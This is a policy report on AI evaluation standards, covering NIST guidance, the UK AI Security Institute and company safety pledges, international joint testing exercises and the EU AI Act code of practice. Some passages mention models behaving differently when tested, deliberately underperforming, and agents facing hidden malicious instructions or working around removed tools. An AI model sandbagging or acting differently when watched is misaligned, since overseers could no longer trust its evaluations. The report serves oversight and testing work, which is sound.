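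In its *Comments on Proposed Zero Draft Outline for a Standard on AI* (2025), The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of more than 240 national organisations, asked NIST to mandate tests for bias across legally protected classes such as race, sex, disability and age. It also wanted independent audits, disclosure of the characteristics of training data, continuing consultation with affected communities, and ways to hold developers accountable when their assessments fail. It warned that without accountability the standard would become "simply a checkbox exercise".

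The coalition is right that the standard lacks consequences for companies that ignore it, but NIST cannot impose them through a voluntary standard. The coalition also did not specify a metric or a limit for acceptable bias, so its proposal would need more work before two laboratories could apply it in the same way. Industry and civil society both want a more specific document than NIST outlined. They disagree mainly about whether companies should face penalties for ignoring it, which is for legislators to decide.

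### NIST's guidance on benchmarks

NIST can publish guidance under its own name much faster than it can get a standard through ISO. One example is AI 800-2, CAISI's January 2026 draft on benchmark evaluations, which is more concrete than the testing outline because it covers only one type of test. EPIC (2026) and 17 other groups, led by the National Fair Housing Alliance, asked for explicit civil rights requirements in the draft and for benchmarks specific to areas such as housing and lending.

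A companion document, AI 800-3, followed in February and deals with margins of error. A model's score depends partly on which questions happened to be in the benchmark. To allow for this, NIST uses generalised linear mixed models, a standard family of statistical methods. If *p* is the chance of a correct answer, a simple version is:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = the model's ability + the question's easiness

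The analyst treats the questions as a random sample from a larger pool to estimate how well the model would do on similar questions it hasn't been tested on. NIST applied the approach to 22 frontier models on three benchmarks and found that in many cases it quantified uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. If a legal rule applied its limit to the top of the margin of error, two laboratories with the same raw score but different statistical methods could reach opposite conclusions about compliance.

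NIST's August 2026 draft gives organisations a four-stage method for building customised assessments in place of "one-size-fits-all tests", according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). Customised assessments may well be more informative for a hospital choosing software, but they would be less informative for a regulator comparing five developers.

### Judging whether a standard works

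In *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, Lane (2026) proposes a way to find out whether standards lead people to test AI better. The number of documents a standards body publishes is easy to count, but it is weak evidence of better testing. NIST published the report in January, though it does not necessarily reflect the agency's views.

Lane borrows the "theory of change" from research on social programmes. A standard's designers describe in advance how they expect inputs, such as experts' time, to lead to activities, then outputs, outcomes and finally goals. The output is the published standard. The main outcome is adoption, because a standard has no effect unless people use it, and the goals include faster innovation and justified trust. Evaluators collect data at each step, so if the standard fails, they can see where.

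They also need to estimate what would have happened without the standard, because testing might have improved anyway. Lane therefore suggests comparing the change among organisations affected by a standard with the change among similar organisations that are not.

The method would also suit AI 800-2, although Lane's worked examples concern linking government and medical records. The steps are the same even though AI 800-2 is guidance and not yet a consensus standard. The inputs were CAISI's experience of testing models, NIST's research and the public comments. The activities are drafting and revision, and the output is the final document. Developers would adopt it by following its advice in their published test reports, for instance by giving margins of error. The goal would be results that buyers and regulators can rely on.

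Suppose, with invented figures, that 30% of reports from future adopters gave margins of error before the guidance and 70% did afterwards. Among developers that ignored it, the share rose from 30% to 50%. The guidance would then get credit for 20 percentage points, not 40:

(70 − 30) − (50 − 30) = 20

Even the 20 might be an overestimate. Lane warns that organisations that choose to take part in standards may differ from those that don't, and careful developers might have improved faster anyway. A government buyer could reduce this problem by requiring the guidance in some contracts a year before others, ideally choosing the first group at random.

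There is only slight evidence of adoption so far. In July 2026 the international network of government testing bodies, NAAIMES (2026), referred its readers to AI 800-2 for help with testing agents. Lane counts citations as a signal, but this citation is not very independent because the United States belongs to the network.

Adoption is also an incomplete measure of an evaluation standard, since many laboratories could adopt a bad one. A more direct test would give the same model to twenty competent teams, let half use the guidance, and see whether their scores agreed more closely than the others'. This would take weeks, whereas Lane notes that agricultural research typically took 11 to 20 years to produce benefits.

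One weakness of the report is that Lane says consensus standards developed with their users "inevitably increase innovation", which is one of the things the method is supposed to test. Nobody has yet applied the method to an AI standard, and Lane presents it as a starting point for discussion, but it would still be better than counting publications.

### A common test in place of a common text

In July 2026 NIST started the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which avoids much of the argument over wording by giving every model the same hidden test. An outside organisation supplies an unpublished dataset and a task to perform on it. Developers submit models, and NIST runs them in a closed environment and scores them all the same way. Because the developers never see the data, they cannot train a model on the answers, deliberately or by accident.

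NIST (2026) plans a public leaderboard showing the dataset, task, model, metric, score and uncertainty for each result. The questions would stay secret, but outsiders could see what NIST measured and how each model did. This is roughly the balance that the government's classified cyber benchmarks lack.

The programme is still small. It launched with three tests and results from one model, and NIST hopes eventually to have hundreds. The first tests use image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. None was designed to show whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a power station. NIST's *FAQs* also caution against expecting similar performance on other data and tasks, and say that the agency's reports do not endorse any product.

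AITE gives good answers to three of the five questions from the first section: what to measure, by what method and who checks. Two models given the same test get comparable scores, even if an ISO committee hasn't yet agreed on a definition of testing. But a shared test can still be poor, and keeping its questions secret makes its flaws harder for outsiders to find. NIST would have to let independent experts inspect the hidden questions before anyone attached a penalty to the score.

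Participation is also voluntary for developers, and no score counts as a failure. A government department could require its own suppliers to reach a minimum score by writing one into their contracts. It would first need a test that matched the job, and would have to set the minimum itself.

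## The UK AI Security Institute and the company pledges it relies on

CAISI is short of both money and legal power, so its record cannot show which shortage matters more. Britain's AI Security Institute is a better test because it has generous funding and skilled staff but no legal power over AI companies. Ministers renamed it from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025 to reflect a focus on security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. In July 2026, they moved it into the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

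### What the money buys

The AI Security Institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, with experience in companies, universities and nonprofit laboratories. Jade Leung, whom it has listed as its chief technology officer, previously led OpenAI's governance team. In 2024 Araujo and colleagues put the institute's funding at £100 million until 2030. The institute now seems to get much more, since ABC News' comparison with CAISI implies an annual budget of about $80 million. The latest national Budget added £500 million, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), but that money also has to pay for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, and the government gave no separate figure for the institute.

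The institute tests models before and after release and publishes research on subjects from hacking to political persuasion. It also maintains Inspect, open-source software that companies, governments and academics can use to run standardised safety tests. Its testers reportedly found several serious flaws in a model that could have helped someone develop biological weapons, and the developer fixed them before launch, which improved safety without the need for a law.

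A tester also needs money to pay for enough computing time. In July 2026 the institute warned that low-budget tests can understate how dangerous a model is at hacking, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A model that fails with a small amount of computing time may succeed with more, so a poorly funded tester could report a reassuring result because it stopped early. The institute advises reading every estimate of cyber risk alongside the computing budget behind it. A standard with a pass mark would also need to set that budget, or developers could lower their models' risk scores by spending less on the test.

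Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers who give outside assessors access to non-public information usually do so through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. They add that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of these assessments. This finding covers outside assessors in general, but even a well-funded government institute has little protection against the same pressures if it depends on voluntary access.

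### When a developer withholds a model

In September 2026, Anthropic made Mythos 5.1 available to a group of American organisations without first giving it to the institute. Kelly (2026) reports in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations. The news raised fears in Britain that Washington alone would review frontier models, Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*.

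An opposition leader asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham about it in Parliament on 9 September, and Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security. A government spokesperson said the institute was still working closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. This was a fair defence of the institute's work in general but did not explain what had happened to Mythos 5.1.

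A likely explanation emerged two weeks later, when Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) cites an American official who said this was the policy for every new frontier model. The aim was to secure American systems before partners got access. Anthropic had said only that it was working with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners.

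The institute could not demand the model, fine Anthropic or delay the release, so the British government turned to diplomacy. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would keep its early access after all, and said he was "very confident" that it could test the latest models. When reporters asked whether the arrangement would last, he replied that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

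The institute's reputation may well have helped Narayan's case, since American companies and officials benefit from its findings, but the negotiations were private, so it is hard to know how much. The episode shows that a company can leave out the best-funded institute of its kind without breaking any British rule.

### The White House and Seoul commitments

Besides its own agreements with companies, the institute relies on public pledges that make outside testing a normal part of releasing a model. In July 2023, Google and several other leading AI companies made voluntary commitments at the White House. One was to publish a report for every major public release more powerful than the best existing models, according to Fortune (2025).

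In May 2024 Google, OpenAI and others signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul that Britain and South Korea co-hosted. The signatories promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks, and to disclose "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments were involved in testing.

Because the pledge includes the words "if at all", a company could keep it by announcing that it had shown its model to no government. The pledge covers disclosure and gives British testers no right of access. A company that honoured it would still tell the public when it had left the institute out.

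### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report, and said the model beat rivals by "meaningful margins" on industry benchmarks. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, said the release was "experimental". Doshi said Google had already run safety tests and would publish a model card, a document describing how a company built and tested a model, at the production launch. But Google had already offered the model to all its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions, according to TIME.

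Google published a short model card 22 days after the release. On 28 April it added a 17-page document with detailed results, in which it reported "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. It mentioned outside testers in the document but did not name them.

On 29 August the campaign group PauseAI UK published *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), an open letter to the head of Google DeepMind from 60 British parliamentarians, later 63. The signatories accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments and called this "a troubling breach of trust". They asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public could use it, to set a timetable for safety reports, and to name the government bodies and other outsiders that tested each model, with dates.

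A Google DeepMind spokesperson denied that the company had broken its promises, telling TIME, "We're fulfilling our public commitments, including the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments." The spokesperson said Google's models undergo rigorous checks "as part of our development process", including by the institute, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". Google also named three private testers: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But the company told TIME it had given the institute the model only after the March release.

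The two sides disagree mainly about the word "deployment". If an experimental release does not count, Google could argue that the institute had the model before deployment. Under the parliamentarians' definition, deployment begins when the public gets access, so both the institute's access and the safety report came too late to influence the release. Their definition is more convincing, because labelling a product "experimental" does not make its capabilities less dangerous. But Google was able to apply its own definition, since no independent body had the authority to interpret the pledge.

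Google was also fairly slow to say whether the institute had tested the model. Fortune (2025) reported that Google did not say in April, although it had given the institute earlier Gemini models. The public got an answer only after months of questions from journalists and a campaign in Parliament.

### How well do companies keep their promises?

TIME and *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that other companies also published safety information late, in brief form or not at all in 2025.

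| Company and product | What it published | Its explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | A short model card after 22 days, then detailed results after 34 | The release was "experimental" |
| OpenAI, Deep Research | A safety report after 22 days | It had already done "rigorous safety testing" |
| OpenAI, GPT-4.1 | No technical safety report | It was "not a frontier model" |
| Meta, Llama 4 | A model card about as brief as Google's first one | None reported |
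| xAI, Grok 4 | No safety report by late August, after a July release | None reported |

OpenAI's explanation for GPT-4.1 is reasonable given the wording of the White House pledge, which covered only models more powerful than the best available. OpenAI said its reasoning models beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. But OpenAI itself decided that the pledge did not apply. The table cannot be used to estimate how often companies comply, because journalists and campaigners picked these cases for being bad, and releases with prompt reports attracted less attention.

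In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) rates six systems of oversight instead of individual companies. They include the UK AI Security Institute and the companies' voluntary commitments. Rost rates each system as strong, adequate, strained or failing on six questions. The accountability question is whether outsiders can get information, demand an explanation before an independent body, and see that body impose consequences. Rost describes the voluntary commitments as the weakest institutional design of the six.

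Rost developed the framework and assigned these ratings alone, so another analyst might rate borderline cases differently. Six examples are also too few to show whether oversight weakens because models are more capable or because companies designed weak pledges. But the accountability question fits the Google dispute well. Journalists extracted some information and parliamentarians got a short reply, but nobody could rule on whether the reply was adequate or penalise Google if it wasn't.

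### Should the tester also be the regulator?

There is a good argument for keeping the institute separate from any regulator. A company that expects a fine for every flaw has reason to send lawyers to meet the testers and show them as little as possible. If the testers cannot punish the company, it can give them an unfinished model, explain how the safeguards work and ask for help fixing them. The biological weapons flaws show what this cooperation can achieve. The institute can also change its tests as soon as it learns something new, whereas a regulator may have to consult on new requirements and defend them in court.

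Cooperation also has drawbacks. An institute may hesitate to embarrass a developer over its current model because it wants access to the next one. A company can also withdraw without public notice. The public didn't learn of Google's late handover for months, and outsiders first learned from the press that Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1.

Parliament could address these problems without turning the institute into a regulator. It could require companies to provide access and have a separate authority enforce that duty, leaving the institute with no power to fine. Companies might cooperate less willingly under compulsion, so the law would have to specify what access includes, such as a version of the model without safeguards and the technical logs. A smaller reform would require a developer to state, on the day of release, which government bodies had tested the model and when they received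 it. This would reveal little commercially sensitive information and prevent companies from withdrawing from testing without public notice.

### The promised law and the Manchester Compact

Britain has no law specifically for frontier AI safety. During the 2024 election campaign Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary, said he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests. By February 2025 the government had reportedly delayed its plans to align more closely with the Trump administration. In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, a speaker complained that ministers had promised binding rules for the most powerful models and then stalled (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

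Two parliamentary committees have since called for action. On 14 September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), in which its chair, Alex Sobel, called for new legislation and a single AI regulator "with the teeth to ensure enforcement". The committee made 20 recommendations, including due diligence duties for both developers and the organisations that use their systems. The government had two months to reply, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (Rijo, 2026).

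The second committee addressed model testing more directly. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised the institute's work but listed ten gaps in the law around it. Britain has no legal power to access models or stop a deployment, and no independent verification of companies' safety claims. The committee warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the government and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. It also wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks are acceptable.

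On 30 November Burnham called for an international agreement on AI safety, the "Manchester Compact", which Britain will seek to conclude during its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. It has four principles:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
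- AI serves good purposes, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The third principle comes closest to an evaluation duty, but it does not specify what the experts would test, what access they would get or what would happen to a company that refused. The first is even harder to turn into a standard. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the institute's leaders told Burnham in a letter the day before that there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. Nobody can yet write a reliable pass-or-fail test for whether a model does so. The institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and these may fill some of the gaps.

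The government is more willing to regulate cybersecurity than AI. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require essential services, data centres and IT providers to report serious attacks within 24 hours, with tougher fines for those that don't comply. AI developers have no equivalent duty to let the institute test their models.

A British testing law would also have limits, because American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models. Parliament could make testing a condition of offering a model to British customers. That rule would have covered Gemini 2.5 Pro but not Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to American organisations. If the US government told a company to keep a model from British testers, the company could obey both governments by delaying its British launch. An international agreement could prevent this, but only if the United States joined it.

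## International joint tests and the problem of comparable results

An international testing agreement can work only if laboratories in different countries get roughly the same result from the same test. If a British laboratory found that a model crossed a legal limit and a Japanese laboratory found that it didn't, the developer would cite the Japanese result. Ten government testing bodies have worked on this problem since November 2024, when they formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They represent Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 they renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations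 driven forward*.

### Three joint exercises

The network has published three joint exercises. Members wanted to compare testing methods more than models, so they mostly used models that anyone can download.

| Exercise | Who ran the tests | Models | Tasks | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October–November 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School maths, reading comprehension, multilingual questions | 14 in the multilingual test, which only the US team ran |
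| Multilingual safety, February 2025 | Singapore, with separate runs by Japan and Australia | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | Up to 699 prompts per language on privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards | 10 |
| Agents: fraud and data leaks, July 2025 | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea | Two anonymous models, one of them downloadable | 156 tasks per language | 9 |
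| Agents: hacking, July 2025 | Britain, the EU, Australia | Two anonymous downloadable models | 119 hacking challenges | No comparison |

Canada and Kenya also translated prompts and graded answers in the 2025 exercises.

The pilot in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives the clearest comparison between laboratories. Three teams gave the same model the same primary-school maths problems, showed it eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. Accuracy was at first 89.9% for Singapore's team, 94.8% for Britain's and 96.4% for the American team. The teams then shared their code and logs and found two mundane causes: how their software picked the final answer out of the model's text, and how much text it let the model write. Singapore's score rose to 96.2% with no change to the model. The British and American scores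 were still 1.6 points apart, although neither team had estimated its own margin of error at more than 0.6.

The gap was wider on a reading test that includes unanswerable questions to check whether the model makes up answers. The American team scored the model at 82.7, Singapore's at 77.5 and Britain's at 73.3. If the law had required a score of at least 80, the model would have passed in the American team's test and failed in the other two.

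The 2025 exercises provide less evidence about differences between laboratories. In the multilingual exercise, Singapore ran the tests in every language, while Japan and Australia each repeated the tests in one language on a slightly different computing set-up. In the hacking tests, the laboratories started from a common baseline and then each changed different settings, so the results are better evidence of how much a setting matters than of how closely two laboratories agree.

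The United States did not take part in the agent exercise. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, a November 2026 study of testing capacity, found no later joint exercise. The network's main product in 2026 was its written guidance.

### Why the results differ

Prompts caused the differences on the pilot's reading test. The American team spent extra time refining its instructions and asked for step-by-step reasoning, while the other two gave basic instructions. In the hacking tests, however, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that changing the prompts had no significant overall effect. On the easier of the two hacking benchmarks, extra instructions lowered one model's average from 56.5% to 50.8%. A tester therefore has to try several prompts on each model, and a standard that imposed one prompt on every model would favour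 whichever model it suited.

An agent's tools also affect its results. When testers took away an agent's tool for running Python programs or its tool for typing system commands, success rates fell slightly. This was a fairly mild test because Python and the command line were still installed, and the agents usually found a way around the loss, such as running system commands from inside a Python program. But the workarounds could take many more tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes). Without the Python tool, one model used about 13 times as many tokens on the easier benchmark, and the other about 120 times as many.

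Faults in the test environment were a more serious problem. A keyword search found signs of them, such as missing files or failed connections, in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. The instructions for one task referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", and this mistake caused four failures in ten attempts. Seah and colleagues note that stronger models would probably have worked around most of these faults, but the scores may understate what the tested models could do.

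The number of attempts can change a result more than any of these settings. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of completing a hacking task each time it tries, and each attempt is independent. The chance that it succeeds at least once in 20 attempts is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

Two laboratories could honestly report 5% and 64% for the same model and task if one gave the success rate for a single attempt and the other gave the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts, known as "pass@20". Pass@20 suits a threat such as hacking, where an attacker can often keep trying and needs only one success. The single-attempt rate is more useful to a hospital that needs the right answer first time. A standard has to fix both the number of attempts and the way testers combine their results. On the easier hacking benchmark, where each model had ten attempts per task, one model succeeded on some attempts and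 failed on others for 57% of the tasks, and the other model did so for 49%.

Token limits determine how long a model can keep working. In the pilot, they helped produce the false gap in maths scores. In the hacking tests, however, doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens per attempt produced almost no extra successes. One model reached the limit in about 81% of its failures on the harder benchmark, often because it was repeating itself. Seah and colleagues warn that a low limit could hold back more capable models, and the British institute's July 2026 warning about low-budget hacking tests supports this concern. A limit that was generous in 2025 may be too low for a newer model, so a standard should require testers to keep raising the limit until the score stops improving.

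In the hacking tests, one of the two models also did worse at high temperatures, where output is more random, while the other was largely unaffected. The affected model is Model E in the report's analysis but Model F in its key findings. A regulator would need to find out which is correct before basing a temperature rule on this report.

Test results can differ because graders disagree about the same answers. Testers often use another language model to mark answers, because human graders are slow and expensive. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI grader's marks with human ones in the multilingual exercise. The two disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, including 18.9% in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. The most common reason was that a model gave a warning followed by harmful help, and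 the AI grader accepted the warning as enough.

Japan's figures show that the choice of grader could determine whether a model meets a legal limit. Human graders judged 81 of one model's 400 answers unacceptable, or about 20%. The AI grader flagged only 41 of these, which gave a rate of about 10%. If the limit were 15%, the model would fail with human graders and pass with the AI one. The human graders could see the AI grader's marks, which may have made the gap smaller than it would otherwise have been.

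Agents are harder to grade because someone has to judge a whole sequence of actions. *International joint testing exercise*, a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute, reports average disagreement with human graders of about 23% for one AI grader and 28% for the other. Human graders also disagree with each other. They had to decide, for example, whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. More graders would not settle that question unless the standard defined what counts as harm.

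Translation can change what a test measures. Canada's team graded Cantonese answers against Canadian law and found that one prompt, about infringing the copyright on T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, no longer described an offence because the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. In the agent exercise, translators sometimes changed a name in a task but not in the matching tool, so the tool failed.

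Poor language skills can also make an agent look safer than it is. Both agents resisted hidden malicious instructions better in Farsi than in English. Canada's team suspected that the agents were worse at following instructions in Farsi, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved. A regulator that looked only at the pass rate would have concluded that the agents were safer in Farsi.

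If a model has seen a test's questions and answers in training, every laboratory that uses those questions may report the same misleadingly high score. The pilot used public benchmarks, and its organisers acknowledged that at least two were probably too easy to distinguish between strong models. These weaknesses were not a serious problem for comparing methods, but they would be for a legal test. The network recommends keeping questions or answers private, as NIST does in its hidden tests. Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested.

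### Chance and the number of tasks

Two laboratories could remove all these differences and still disagree by chance. Suppose each draws 100 tasks at random from a large pool, and the model's true success rate across the pool is 50%. The 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) ≈ 0.098

This means that about 95% of such tests will give a score within ten points of the true rate, so roughly between 40% and 60%. If the law counts any score above 50% as dangerous, one laboratory could get 46% and pass the model while another gets 54% and fails it. Neither has made a mistake. With 1,000 tasks, the margin falls to about ±3 points:

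1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 0.031

A bigger test leaves fewer models in the uncertain range, although the result for a model exactly on the limit will still be close to a coin toss. A model with a true rate of 45% would land on the wrong side of the limit about 13% of the time in a test with 100 tasks, but less than 0.1% of the time in a test with 1,000.

Halving the margin of error requires four times as many tasks, and realistic agent tasks are slow to build and run. Cybench, the harder benchmark in the hacking tests, has only 40 tasks, which would give a margin of about ±15 points for a model with a 50% success rate. The network's laboratories ran each task ten times, which reduces the effect of luck on a particular task but cannot show how the model would do on tasks outside the set.

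The margin of error also covers only sampling error. Singapore's original maths score was more than six points too low because of its software settings, and testing a thousand more problems would have narrowed the margin of error without correcting the score. A standard needs both a minimum number of tasks and a check by a second laboratory that did not write the first one's code.

### What the network has agreed

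Members met in San Diego in December 2025, and UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published the following February, lists eight areas of agreement. Members agreed, for example, that testers should state their purpose before they start, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and give estimates of uncertainty. NIST called the consensus "preliminary". The open questions, which should interest legislators at least as much, include how flexible report templates should be, how much detail testers should publish about dangerous capabilities, and how to test a whole AI system and not just the model inside it.

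The more detailed guidance, which is not binding, followed in July 2026. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) says it is meant to help third-party evaluators and organisations that assess models for governments and businesses.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says in its guidance that testers should always score models the same way, but may need to vary prompts and settings if they want to find out what each model can do. A standard for dangerous capabilities could therefore require equal effort on each model instead of identical prompts. It might fix the computing budget and the number of hours testers spend on tuning. It might also require them to record every setting they try, partly because effort is harder to check than the wording of prompts.

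The network also asks testers to record which company's servers ran the model, because the same model can have materially different abilities on different hosts. Outputs still vary slightly at a temperature of zero, so testers should repeat each task.

The guidance falls well short of a legal test. It doesn't cover attempts to break safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a person do something harmful, most of the special problems of agents, or how to interpret the results. A regulator who followed it would have a more trustworthy number but no advice on whether the number was too high. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that members will give particular attention to agents next.

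### Is it too early for legal thresholds?

Some specialists think governments should wait for better science before they write evaluation results into law. Fort sensibly proposes judging a practice's maturity by whether current research provides enough evidence to standardise and potentially enforce it. By that measure, most numerical thresholds are not ready. Competent government teams got scores more than nine points apart on a simple reading test, and AI graders disagreed with people on about a quarter of agent tasks. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, likewise describe evaluation methods as still maturing, although American states have begun to legislate for outside checks.

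With a bad threshold, a developer might face penalties for a laboratory's software error, or a dangerous model might pass because the testers stopped too early.

A law could first require developers to use documented methods, give testers access and report the results in full, then add pass marks once the measurements are good enough. The pilot supports this approach, because the teams found the cause of the maths gap by sharing their code and logs, without needing a scientific breakthrough. Fort also notes that NIST's 2024 standards plan already listed shared testing practices as ready for standardisation, but said techniques for explaining how models work needed more research.

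Most of what the network agreed in San Diego concerns methods and reporting, so a first law could draw on it without deciding the open questions. The law could require developers to file a test plan before testing starts, state the number of tasks, attempts and tokens, and keep complete logs. It could also require a second laboratory to repeat part of the testing, subject to the law's rules on evaluators' independence. A regulator could check compliance with each of these duties now and fine developers that ignored them. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* treats good reporting as a prerequisite for meaningful oversight. Public reports might still need to omit some details, and Canada's institute accepts that testers should withhold material such as weapons questions and methods for bypassing safeguards.

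This reply has the same weakness as NIST's outline, because until a public body sets a limit, a developer could perform every duty and still release a dangerous model. Leaving the limit for later could also mean a long delay. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents large developers, wants evaluation science and best practice to advance "in parallel to longer-term standards", which is reasonable but gives no date. China already uses numerical pass marks for chatbots.

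The argument that testing methods are too immature is also much stronger for some limits than for others. Present methods can reliably distinguish a model that completes 5% of tasks from one that completes 90%, provided that the tasks are sound and the testers have made a serious effort, but they cannot reliably distinguish 48% from 52%. A government could therefore set a rough limit for the most severe risks and order a larger second test whenever the limit falls within the first result's margin of error. This would sometimes delay a harmless model, and legislators would have to decide whether to accept that.

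For finer limits, a law could set a condition for moving to the second stage. For example, it might require the regulator to propose a pass mark once five laboratories had tested the same models and got scores within five points of one another. Both numbers are illustrative. Outside experts would also need to examine the tasks, because agreement between laboratories would not prove that the test measured the right thing. Such a condition would give developers and governments a reason to pay for comparisons. The network has published no comparisons since July 2025, and without new ones, waiting will give legislators little evidence that the science is ready.

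## The EU AI Act, its code of practice and its technical standards

The European Union passed the AI Act in 2024 without waiting for the measurements to improve. It gave developers binding duties in fairly general terms and left most of the technical detail to others. For the most capable general-purpose models, independent experts wrote a code of practice with comments from companies, academics and campaigners. For "high-risk" systems, committees of the European standards bodies are writing technical standards. These systems include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates people for credit, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview page.

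### The duty to evaluate a model

The Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic, to train it. A common estimate multiplies six by the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and by the number of tokens in the training data. Llama 3.1 405B, the model in the first international joint test, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

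6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

That puts it at nearly four times the threshold. Computing power is a crude measure of danger, but a company can calculate it before training starts. The company must notify the Commission, the EU's executive, when it knows a model will qualify.

Article 55 requires developers to evaluate these models, including through adversarial testing, "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and keep the model secure. Because evaluations must reflect the state of the art, the duty can become stricter as the science improves, without a new vote. But the joint tests showed that few standardised protocols exist, and developers cannot tell from the Act alone how many attempts to give a model or which scores should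 cause concern.

The duty applies to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Placing a model on the market includes supplying it free in the course of business, so Google's "experimental" label for Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably have made no difference. But Google released that model before the duties began in August 2025, and developers of such older models generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm WSGR.

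### What the code of practice requires

The code appeared in July 2025, after a process with nearly 1,000 participants (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). Participants did not all have the same opportunities. In its announcement *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission promised model developers dedicated workshops, but said only that the chairs planned to invite civil society groups and downstream companies to additional ones.

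The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) is the only one of the code's three chapters that deals with dangerous capabilities. The four main risks it covers are cyberattacks, loss of human control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories accept that they will often have to adopt "at least the state of the art" unless they can conclusively rule out a risk with a less advanced method.

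The provisions on elicitation are the most useful part for a tester. Developers must use techniques that reduce the chance of underestimating a model, such as adjusting its computing time, giving it tools and fine-tuning it. They must put in at least as much effort as the people likely to misuse the model could. They must also guard against a model deliberately performing badly because it is being tested. These provisions address the problem of low-budget hacking tests without setting a budget that would soon be out of date.

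According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the code also requires "qualified independent external evaluators" to assess models for systemic risk. The evaluators need relevant technical expertise and must follow strict security and confidentiality rules. Developers give them adequate access, which can include "model activations, gradients, logits, chains-of-thought" and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Activations and gradients are numbers from inside the model, logits are its raw scores for each possible next token, and a chain of thought is its written reasoning. The code suggests that at least 20 working days would be enough for most evaluations.

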